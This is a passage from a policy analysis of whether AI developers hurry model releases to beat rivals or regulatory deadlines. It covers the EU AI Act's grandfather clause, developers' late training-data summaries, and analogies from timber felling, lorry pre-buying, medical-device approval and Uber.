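**Stronger lock-in should lead developers to release earlier.** Qi expects this effect in business products, assuming that businesses find it harder to switch than consumers do. But sales figures suggest that consumers find it harder, since OpenAI has kept its lead among them and lost it among businesses. If the theory is right, developers should hurry most to release consumer chatbots.

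**Small improvements should come out faster than large ones.** A developer with a big lead has time to polish its product, while one with a slight lead has to release its product before that lead disappears. Two small improvements fit this pattern: Gemini 4 Neon came out three weeks after Carbon, and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after its predecessor. But small improvements also take less time to make, so the same pattern would appear in a market without competition.

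**A larger first-mover advantage should shorten staged releases.** A developer gives up most of the advantage of being early while only a few customers have access, so it loses more by limiting access when that advantage is large. OpenAI took nine months to publish GPT-2 in 2019, Google took six weeks to open Bard in 2023, and in 2026 Google took 13 days to open Gemini 4 Argon after announcing it. The shorter periods suggest a trend, but the three products are very different. Qi also predicts that staging becomes more valuable when a model might do more harm, and developers have become more careful with models that are good at hacking. Google offered the cybersecurity version of Gemini 3.8 Flash only through a controlled programme for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and maintainers of widely used software.

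Qi leaves an empirical test to future work, and *Plotting AI model release cadence* measures only pace. A proper test of clustering would use a fixed definition of a launch and count the pairs of launches by different developers that fell within three days of each other. A researcher could then shift each developer's whole calendar by a random number of weeks and count again, thousands of times. Shifting preserves weekdays and each company's pace but removes any alignment caused by responses to rivals. If the real calendar contained more close pairs than nearly all the shifted ones, chance would be a poor explanation. Conferences and holidays would still need separate treatment, because they draw every company to the same weeks.

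To test the prediction about staged releases, the same researcher would need the date when the first outsiders got access to each model and the date when everyone did. Developers publish the second date much more consistently than the first.

### Rivals or rules?

Rivalry is the best-documented motive. Reporters with inside sources said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-5.2 earlier than planned because of a competitor. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic did the same with Opus 4.6, though only by minutes. For GPT-4o, the change of date is still an allegation. All of this evidence is testimony or reporting, and no internal document about any of these launches has settled the matter.

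Company policies also show that developers take rivals into account. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training or delay releases when its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop while other developers carried on. The change removed an obstacle to hurrying, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic hurried any particular model.

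The evidence probably covers safety delays better than rushed launches. A company that delays a model for safety has good reason to announce it, as OpenAI did with Astra, while one that launches early to upstage a rival will say the model is ready. Outsiders therefore learn about delays from press interviews and about rushed launches from leaks, and some rushed launches must have gone unnoticed.

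None of these launches comes with direct evidence that its developer wanted to release before a rule took effect. No insider has said that a date moved because a law was about to apply, and GPT-5 came out five days after the EU's duties for such models began. Governments did affect some dates in 2026, but in the clearest case, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at officials' request. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), Anthropic did mention regulation when it loosened its safety policy, but it complained that the United States had no federal AI safety rules to restrain its competitors.

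## Do laws reward models released before they apply?

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act is a grandfather clause that covers both general-purpose models and the systems companies build with them. It gives frontier models a small advantage, but it can give a large one to software that rarely changes.

### What Article 111 gives to older products

The EU rewrote parts of Article 111 in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The consolidated text, available in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, now has these terms:

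| Product | On the EU market before | Advantage over newer products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated |
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
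| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to every system regardless of when it was released.

Commentaries disagree about the cut-off for high-risk systems, partly because Article 111 no longer gives a date for them. It now refers to the day Chapter III of the Act applies, and different parts of that chapter apply on different days. The requirements for high-risk systems are in Sections 1 to 3, which apply from the two dates in the table. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act* gives 2 August 2026, which was the cut-off in the original Act of 2024.

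According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the launch date of a general-purpose model only determines when the Act's duties begin, but a high-risk system launched before the rules for such systems apply may never have to comply. By contrast, EU product safety law normally sets a date after which nobody can sell the old version.

A single sale can secure this exemption. According to the Omnibus's preamble, a company that lawfully sells one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same type and model without extra obligations, as long as the design stays the same. For example, a vendor that sold one copy of a hiring system on 1 December 2027 could sell a thousand more under the exemption over the next ten years.

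The vendor would lose the exemption if it made a "significant change". Hogan Lovells takes this to mean an unplanned change after launch that affects the system's logic, its algorithms or other key design decisions. Companies that build hiring software on a frontier model may find such changes hard to avoid, because they have to replace the model when its developer retires it, and that could well count as significant.

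### When is a model new?

Developers update their models constantly, so the value of the 2027 deadline depends on whether an updated model counts as the old one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

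The guidelines tie a model's identity to its large pre-training run. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) concludes that no later change by the original developer creates a new model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) finds only that the guidelines "lend weight to an argument" that an updated model keeps the old deadline, and recommends examining each case.

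Suppose Alder launched a model in Europe in July 2025 and sold three improved versions over the next two years, all from the same pre-training run. On this reading, Alder could wait until August 2027 to comply for all four models. If it had launched the original in September 2025, it would have had to comply from the first day. The first version's launch date could therefore matter for two years, even though each version sells well for only a few months.

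Another company that modifies Alder's model has less freedom. If it uses more than a third as much computing power as Alder used to train the original, the Commission will normally treat it as the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own. Earlier working documents applied the same threshold to original developers, but the Commission seems to have dropped this. In principle, an original developer could now use more computing power for later training than for pre-training and still keep the old date.

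*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), published by the law firm Simmons & Simmons a month before the duties began, argued for a more generous exemption that would cover every modified version of an exempt model, whoever made it. The firm wrote that it would be "farcical" for a minor tweak to bring obligations that the entire original model did not have. That is a fair objection to regulating small changes, but it doesn't justify exempting a company that has rebuilt most of the model.

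### An invitation to hurry?

While the Omnibus was still being negotiated, several critics warned that it would encourage companies to rush systems to market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called Article 111 "a loophole" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026). He expected companies to hurry out the riskier systems in particular, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring system launched before December 2027, which could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, predicted that some companies would "quickly push risky AI systems onto the market" to save the cost of complying.

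(Soares gives 31 December 2030 as the deadline for systems used by public authorities. The final law has 2 August 2030.)

The EU postponed the rules because companies had no practical way to follow them. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would check compliance. The Omnibus's preamble concludes that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. Industry's lawyers agreed. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) called the old date "practically challenging", and Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* notes that draft guidance on which systems are high-risk arrived only weeks before the rules were first due to start. The technical standards still hadn't appeared by August 2026.

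This is a good argument for a delay but not for a permanent exemption, because a company that can't comply in 2026 for lack of standards can comply once they exist. The original Act gave other reasons for the exemption, namely legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people already using a system. Hogan Lovells finds them unconvincing, since a fixed later deadline, like the one for general-purpose models, would also give companies time to adapt.

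The Omnibus delayed the existing exemption's cut-off by 16 months for uses such as hiring, which exempts more systems even if no vendor hurries. If vendors steadily launch 60 new hiring systems a year, the delay exempts another 80. A rush to release before the cut-off would add to that number. It would be most likely in the autumn of 2027, so it is too early to check the critics' prediction.

### What is an exemption worth?

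An exemption is worth roughly the compliance cost a company avoids each year, multiplied by the number of years it sells the product under the exemption. The next two examples use invented costs.

Complying with the high-risk rules would cost a vendor of hiring software €300,000 a year. If the vendor launches just before the cut-off and sells the same design for ten years, the exemption saves it €3 million. If it redesigns the software after four years, it saves €1.2 million. If all its customers are public authorities, it must comply by August 2030, so it saves only about €800,000.

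A frontier developer's duties cost twenty times as much, €6 million a year, but it replaces its model with a newer version after six months, so it also saves €3 million.

That sum could be more than half a year's sales for a small software vendor. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so it took in €3 million in less than half an hour. Even if a developer could use the old deadline for a whole family of models over the full two years, it would save €12 million, or roughly two hours' revenue at that rate. Launching a week earlier could easily cost a developer more than that in lost quality or overtime.

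The saving may be even smaller, because much of the expense is shared between models. A developer that expects to release a successor after the cut-off has to hire compliance staff and write the procedures anyway, although a developer with only one model may never need them.

The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the developer must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and hacking. Most frontier developers say they already do much of this. The calculation would be very different if complying meant changing the model. If a copyright rule forced a developer to discard data and retrain the model, for example, the cost could run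 to hundreds of millions of euros, and a two-year reprieve would justify a rushed launch.

To keep its exemption, the hiring vendor must leave its system's design largely unchanged. If competitors' products improve every year, the vendor may lose more in sales than it saves on paperwork. The incentive to rush a release is therefore strongest in markets where customers rarely change suppliers and don't expect much improvement.

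### GPT-5 and the August 2025 deadline

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties for new general-purpose models began. A launch on 1 August could have given OpenAI two more years to comply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss came out on 5 August, three days after the duties began.

OpenAI might not have needed a public release to meet the deadline. Clifford Chance lists offering customers a model through an API as one way of placing it on the market. Selling access to a few European companies in late July might have been enough, though lawyers would have had to assess the details.

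The simplest explanation is that OpenAI didn't think two extra years were worth rushing the release by a week. That fits the arithmetic above, but at least three other explanations are possible.

OpenAI may have wanted to release GPT-5 before the deadline but not had it ready in time. Nobody outside the company knows whether it tried to launch in July. This explanation is less plausible for all three models, because two companies would have had to narrowly miss the same date.

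The rules were also unclear until shortly before they applied. The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began. At the start of that month, Simmons & Simmons reported that governments and EU institutions were still discussing whether to postpone the duties. A developer would have struggled to plan its spring and summer work around a cut-off date that might change.

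Finally, OpenAI may have believed that GPT-5 already qualified for the 2027 deadline. If the company built it on a pre-training run from an earlier model already on sale in Europe, GPT-5 could share that model's deadline, and missing the cutoff by five days would have made no difference. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which pre-training run it used for GPT-5. The same argument could apply to Claude Opus 4.1, which could count as a further development of Claude Opus 4 from May 2025.

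The evidence on this point is confusing. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, covers the training-data summaries that new models must have. By early December 2026 it listed the summaries for Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss as missing, so the researchers consider both models too late for the old deadline. GPT-5 was listed neither as having a summary nor as missing one. OpenAI states that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so the company accepts that it has current duties for that model.

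GPT-5's release is therefore fairly good evidence that the August deadline didn't cause a rush, but it can't show how OpenAI would behave if an exemption were valuable and everyone knew the terms a year in advance.

### A year in which nobody could fine them

OpenAI also had less reason to care about the exemption because the Commission could not fine developers or take other enforcement action until 2 August 2026. Frontier versions lose market share so quickly that one launched in August 2025 could do most of its business before then, which made the one-year enforcement gap nearly as good as an exemption.

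The training-data summaries show how developers used that year. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a developer must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market. On 9 December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that proper summaries were missing for GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and the Mistral 3 models. OpenAI had described GPT-5's training data in one sentence. All three companies had explicitly accepted the duty by signing the EU's code of practice. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

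The summaries began to appear days before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later, 231 days after that model reached the European market. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, noted that many more developers had by then submitted a summary. It left out older models that don't need one until 2027.

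Open Future, a think tank, offered two explanations for the missing documents. Developers might be holding off until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first. They might also be reluctant to reveal that they all train on much the same material, which is everything they can get from the public internet.

The dates are strong evidence for the first explanation. OpenAI published its two earlier summaries three and four days before the Commission gained its powers, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared in September, the same month as the model. The company went from more than seven months late to roughly on time once fines were possible. Practice may account for part of the improvement, since a second summary is easier to write than the first.

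Developers' reluctance to disclose better explains why the summaries contain so little. Under the template, developers should name the websites they crawled most heavily, but in August the AIAL researchers found that none had named any. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 refers only to types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources. The researchers mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

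Some developers might fairly blame the Commission, which published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. That could excuse a missing summary in August or September, but hardly one in March. The Commission also encouraged developers to expect leniency. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported that it first denied and then confirmed a grace period for companies that signed the code. But Simmons & Simmons believed that private parties could sue over breaches from the first day, so the year still carried some risk.

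Fear of fines hasn't produced full compliance either. By early December the AIAL researchers had found 80 summaries and judged 46 missing, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol and several of Google's Flash models. These judgements are preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may exist, because the researchers had trouble finding the published ones and came across some by accident. In other cases, the researchers and the developer may disagree about what counts as a separate model. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for Sol, which would be legitimate if Sol were built from Luna.

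Microsoft, by contrast, has published summaries for 2023 models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, although the Act gives it until August 2027 to do so. It evidently didn't think the extra time was worth taking, at least for small research models.

Developers could gain much more from the enforcement gap by delaying paperwork than by launching early. From 2 August 2026, the Commission could act against any model whose duties were already in force, however long it had been on sale. A developer that brought a launch forward from September to July 2026 would have gained only a few weeks without the threat of a fine.

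### Late arrivals in Europe

There is much more evidence that regulation leads developers to launch late in Europe than that it leads them to launch early. To measure the delays, GovAI listed language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compared EU and UK release dates with US ones, then used public sources to judge why some releases came late or not at all.

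Of the 375 releases, developers delayed or withheld 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK, or about 41 and 26 releases. The study's total of 68 cases therefore seems to count the two markets separately. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, about 26%. Developers rarely delayed or withheld the most capable model of its day. The worst case in the EU was Claude 3 Opus, which Europeans could not use in Anthropic's web app for 71 days, although software developers there got access at the same time as Americans.

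In the 56 cases that GovAI attributes mainly to regulation, data protection law was a particular obstacle where a company had trained on personal data, and products that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text products. Nine other cases had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or too few supported languages. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the data cover only ten months of the Act's rules for general-purpose models and none of the enforcement period.

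Attributing causes from public sources can go wrong because a company may blame regulators when its product is unfinished, or keep quiet about a legal problem. GovAI's figure of 56 probably reflects the importance of data protection accurately, since European authorities publicly intervened against several AI products, but individual cases could be misattributed in either direction.

The study can't show whether developers hurried any of these releases, because it measures only the gap between the American and European dates. If a developer brought forward a worldwide launch to beat an EU deadline, there would be no gap. GPT-5, for example, would look the same in the data whether OpenAI had rushed it, delayed it or ignored the deadline.

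A better test for haste would count launches in the weeks before and after a cut-off. If developers were rushing, launches would be unusually frequent just before the date and unusually rare afterwards. The GovAI data average about four releases a month. At that rate, chance alone would produce eight or more in a given month about one time in twenty, so even a doubling in July 2025 would be only modest evidence of a rush. The normal number for that month is also hard to estimate because the pace of releases has risen since 2018. High-risk software could provide a clearer answer in late 2027, because many more companies sell it and the exemption is worth more to them.

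### California and New York

American state laws give developers even less reason to launch early. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A model released in 2025 needs no report unless the developer substantially modifies it. But the law's other main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, apply to the company itself, so launching a model early doesn't avoid them.

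New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and applies from 1 January 2027. A developer could launch a model in December 2026 to avoid the New York report on it, but would gain almost nothing because it would still have to publish one for California.

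## Did firms in other industries act before new rules arrived?

American landowners and haulage companies have rushed to act before environmental rules could affect them. Economists can measure this rush better than any among AI developers, because thousands of people made much the same decision. In medical devices, however, firms that went first have waited longer for approval.

### Felling pines before the woodpeckers arrive

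The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners from damaging the habitat of an endangered animal living on their land, but they can cut down the trees it would need before it arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old and may fly up to 15 miles to find them. Under the government's 1985 guidelines, an owner had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and protecting 200 acres could mean giving up $30,000 to $200,000 worth of timber.

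*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) compared 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, using US Forest Service surveys from 1984–85 and 1989–90. All the owners were subject to the same law, but some had no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles and others had hundreds. After adjusting for the age, species and value of the trees, Lueck and Michael estimated that an owner had a 44.1% chance of felling a 50-year-old stand between the surveys if there were no colonies nearby, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171.

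In their model, an owner fells early if doing so costs less than the chance of restrictions multiplied by the loss they would cause. Suppose a stand will be worth $100,000 at the ideal age, or $10,000 if restrictions leave the owner with only pine straw to sell. With a 10% chance of restrictions, the expected loss is $9,000, so the owner should fell early if that costs less. Felling early often cost commercial owners very little, because the most profitable age to fell these pines was only 30 to 35 years. Owners who had kept older trees for scenery or hunting lost some enjoyment by felling them but earned more from timber.

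The evidence isn't conclusive. Plots with many woodpeckers were concentrated in five counties, so something else about those counties could explain part of the difference. When Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the law may already have protected some plots close to colonies, which would hide some of the effect. Daowei Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their trees.

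Owners seem to have stopped felling trees early when the rule became less costly. A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of the practice in the 1990s. The government had drafted guidelines in 1992 that halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it began promising no further restrictions to owners who protected their existing birds. These changes plausibly explain the shift, but the timber market may have changed in other ways too. The threat of restrictions could still start a rush later. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, cutting down mature pines after officials said they were mapping habitat to protect.

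### Buying lorries before the engines change

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set much stricter pollution limits for new lorry engines from 2007. It expected the new engines to add $3,230 to a lorry's price and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. The limits didn't apply to lorries already on the road, so a haulage company could avoid the extra cost by buying early. If it borrowed $100,000 at 8% interest to buy a lorry six months before it needed one, it would pay $4,000 in interest to avoid a surcharge of at least $7,000.

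Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, looked for such purchases in monthly US sales of the heaviest lorries from 1991 to 2015. They had no suitable comparison group, since Canada adopted the same limits at the same time and Mexico followed soon afterwards, so they predicted each month's sales from economic output, oil prices, the season and the year. Actual sales were about 4,000 to 4,450 a month higher than predicted in the seven months before the rule, roughly 30% of an average month's total, and 4,700 to 5,200 a month lower than predicted in the seven months after it. The published version (2018) also reports a spike followed by a matching slump.

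Those monthly figures are less reliable than they look. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins date the rule to July 2007, but FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not*, written for lorry buyers, gives January 2007. If January is right, most of the seven "early" months came after the rule took effect, and the extra sales may have been dealers clearing their stock of old-engine lorries. The method also compares each month's sales with that year's average, so unusually high sales in one part of 2007 have to be offset by low sales in another. This makes a matching slump likely whatever buyers did, and it means the method would largely miss a rush that raised sales throughout 2006.

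The trade press described such a rush. In March 2007, Smith and Lockridge (2007) reported in *2007 Truck Market* that buyers had moved purchases from 2007 to 2006, and that industry analysts estimated the total at around 55,000 lorries. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's monthly figures add up to only about 28,000 to 31,000. The rush was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Economists disagree about whether buyers hurried before other engine rules. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that production in the US and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier standard took effect in 2002. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins didn't find a similarly strong effect for that standard, or for those of 1998 and 2010. They suggest the 2007 engines cost more and used technology that haulage companies didn't yet trust. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck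 Prebuys* (2022) reports a study by the consultancy ERM that found no early buying before any of four federal rules, including the 2007 rule. Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, which analyses the lorry market, called that conclusion nonsense.

Early buying also did less environmental harm than one would expect from the number of old-engine lorries. In Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins's model, the extra lorries push down the price of moving freight, so owners retire the oldest and dirtiest vehicles sooner. Early buying could have raised or lowered pollution overall.

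### Keeping old power plants running

A company can also avoid rules for new equipment by keeping its old equipment longer. Economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who analysed it in 1982 for car emissions standards. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite Maloney and Brady (1988) as evidence that stricter requirements for new generators also slowed the replacement of old ones at American power plants.

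Suppose an old plant produces electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour and its costs rise by $1 a year. A new plant could do it for $45, including the cost of construction, so the owner replaces the old one after five years. If a pollution rule adds $6 to the new plant's costs but exempts the old one, the owner waits 11 years. The air may get dirtier in the meantime, even though every new plant is cleaner.

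The AI equivalent would be a developer that keeps upgrading an old model instead of training a new one. Developers have some reason to do this because the EU gives older models a later deadline, which may also apply to their upgrades. But a frontier developer that kept an old base model for long would lose customers. A vendor of hiring software could more easily keep its old design running for years, like the owner of a power plant.

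### The cost of being the regulator's first case

Landowners and lorry buyers gained by acting early because the rule didn't yet apply to them. The maker of a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker, can't avoid regulation this way, because it can't sell the device until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind took 7.2 months (34%) longer to get approval than later devices of the same kind.

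The earlier version in Stern (2014), *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, covers 847 devices that firms submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA had sorted them into 249 groups by design and function. Stern compared the first applicant in each group with the first firm to apply after the first applicant's device was approved, adjusting for medical specialty, year, firm and access to faster review.

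The first firm to seek FDA approval for a new kind of medical device has to guess what evidence it will need to provide, because device trials can take many forms and the agency often has no written standard. Reviewers ask questions, and the firm answers them or runs another test, usually for at least two rounds. By the end, both know what a good application looks like, and later firms can benefit from the precedent without having paid to set it. In one extreme case, Acorn Cardiovascular thought in 2002 that it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

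Stern used heart devices to test whether unfamiliar technology could also explain the delay. Some were the first in their FDA group even though the agency had already approved a device that worked in much the same way. These still took longer to approve, while being the first to use a technology added no measurable delay. The test is weak, however, because it covers only eight types of device and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a technology delay of several months.

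The effect of written guidance is better evidence that unclear requirements delayed firms. After the FDA published its criteria for a type of device, approvals took about 40% less time. The agency didn't publish guidance for drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, until 2008, after firms had applied for approval of five and received it for four. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because Stern's before-and-after comparison includes only 15 devices submitted after guidance appeared. Reviewers had also gained experience by then, which may have shortened approval times.

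New drugs show the opposite pattern, with each later place in the order of applications adding about 2% to the approval time. This is probably because the FDA has reviewed drugs for much longer and asks for similar evidence each time. Being first is therefore a disadvantage mainly where the regulator hasn't settled what evidence it wants. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies the same argument to medical software in Europe, where a company with a new kind of product may have no specific guidance to follow.

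Stern puts the cost of the delay at more than 7% of the cost of bringing a device to market. A large company can absorb that more easily than a small one, and pioneers were less likely than followers to be financially constrained. But the first device had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, so going first could still be profitable for a company that could afford the delay.

### Which conditions hold for frontier models?

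A firm has the strongest reason to act before a rule takes effect if it knows the starting date, would stay exempt for a long time by doing so, can bring its plans forward cheaply and would lose a lot by complying. The table compares the earlier cases with the EU's 2025 rules for general-purpose AI models.

| Condition | Pines | Lorries | Frontier models in the EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known date | No, only a risk | Yes, years ahead | Yes, but with late guidance |
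| Lasting exemption | While no woodpeckers live there | For the lorry's whole life | Until August 2027 |
| Cheap to act early | Often | Yes, for a few months | Only if the model is nearly ready |
| Costly rule | Yes, up to $200,000 a colony | Yes, up to $10,000 a lorry | No, for most developers |

Woodpecker restrictions had no starting date, but owners still acted early because they could fell their trees whenever the risk seemed too high. Even a proposed rule can prompt early action. Lueck and Michael report that in 1999, after North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland within a few months as in a normal year. A fixed date mainly concentrates the rush just before it. AI developers had such a date in August 2025, though the guidance on it came late.

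The two-year exemption was short, but it would cover most of a frontier model's sales. The model's replacement may need to comply from the first day, whereas a haulage company that bought in 2006 could put off buying the new engines until it next needed a lorry, perhaps many years later.

A developer that has finished its tests and is already serving selected customers could probably launch the model publicly a week early without much trouble. Bringing an unfinished model forward by two months is harder, because the developer would have to cut training or testing. Such a rushed launch would also be easier to notice than the actions of one landowner among thousands, and the developer would have to deal with the same regulator again a few months later.

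The last condition isn't met for large developers under current EU law, because complying costs them little. The weaker response to cheaper engine rules suggests that small costs don't cause much of a rush to act before rules arrive.

Compulsory approval before release could meet all four conditions. The law imagined earlier, for example, would require three months of government testing for every model launched from 1 September. If Alder's model loses market share at the usual rate and its rivals' release dates don't change, a 13-week delay would cost Alder about 27% of the model's lifetime revenue, even after allowing for the market's rapid growth. Alder could avoid that loss by launching on 28 August, provided the law exempted models already on sale. If Birch also had to wait, it would take fewer of Alder's customers and the loss would be smaller.

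If Alder missed the deadline, it would have a reason not to apply first. If the delay Stern found in medical devices carried over, the first review would take about four months instead of three, and Alder's loss would rise to about 35%. Device reviews are much longer and depend on clinical trials, so the percentage delay may not carry over, but a new AI testing office, like the device regulator, would have to learn what evidence to ask for. The nearest real example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an early case in the US reviews of 2026. Alder might do better to let Birch apply first and copy whatever the office accepted.

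## Can an early release shape the rules that follow?

Landowners and lorry buyers took the coming rule as given and acted before it applied to them. A developer can instead release a model before lawmakers have drafted anything, hoping to influence what they write. This could work in four ways. Users may defend a product they have come to rely on. The release may be impossible to reverse. The developer's terms may become a default that everyone else has to contest. Lawmakers may also copy what the developer already does.

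### Users who defend the product

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) takes its title from the practice of entering a business with a plan that relies heavily on getting the law changed. Its main example is Uber. Many American cities limited the number of taxi licences and fixed the fares, while Uber's drivers had no taxi licence and its app set the price. In San Francisco, its first city, Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop. It also cut fares so far that it sometimes paid part of the passenger's trip. Fast growth, which commentators called growing "too big to ban", mattered because every new rider might complain if a politician took Uber away.

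The strategy worked in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap Uber's growth. Barry and Pollman's 2016 draft of the article describes how Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for every car and led users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. But the city capped ride-hailing cars in 2018.

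*Uber Über Regulation?* finds that 31 of the 40 largest US cities approved services like Uber. But *Regulating Uber* describes very different responses in the United States, Germany and Sweden, and *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) finds that the outcome depended on existing local rules. Famous successes also make early release look safer than it is. Napster, which let people swap music, and Aereo, which streamed television, both went bankrupt after losing in court.

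The best measurement comes from *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025), which tracked all 50 American states from 2012 to 2019. A state was more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing if the companies had asked their users to petition for it. But those states also adopted, on average, about 75% more of four safety rules that the companies opposed: higher insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licences and annual vehicle inspections.

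Riders wanted Uber to be legal, but they also wanted safe drivers. The extra rules appeared only where users could write their own message to lawmakers instead of sending the company's. By contrast, states with more ride-hailing lobbyists legalised the service sooner and had looser rules. Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then declined while it kept hiring lobbyists, so the company may have learned that petitions could bring extra rules. Wen and colleagues don't claim to have proved cause and effect. Uber may have called on its users in states that were already heading for stricter rules, and the statistical correction for this is imperfect.

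### Italy's block on ChatGPT

ChatGPT's popularity didn't protect it from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. On 30 March 2023, four months after launch, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI cut off access in Italy. The Garante suspended its order 12 days after issuing it, but gave OpenAI a list of required changes.

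The Garante neither hesitated to act nor backed down without conditions, which suggests that users were not a decisive constituency. One reason may be that its members are appointed and don't have to worry about re-election. Wen and colleagues found that petitions had more effect on legislators in closely contested states.

In November 2024 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the first generative AI fine under EU privacy law. A court in Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land explains that the judge ruled only on jurisdiction and didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and in February 2024 Ireland's regulator recognised it as the company's European base. From then on the case belonged to Ireland, and Italy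 should have handed it over.

Launching early weakened OpenAI's legal position at first. Because it had no European base, it was answerable to every national authority there until it opened an office. But it gained time, because it kept selling ChatGPT in Italy for most of the three years the case took. Slow enforcement benefits any company, regardless of how many users it has.

### Releases that nobody can undo

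In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but society doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which a government may entrench a bad rule by acting too soon or leave people exposed to harm by waiting.

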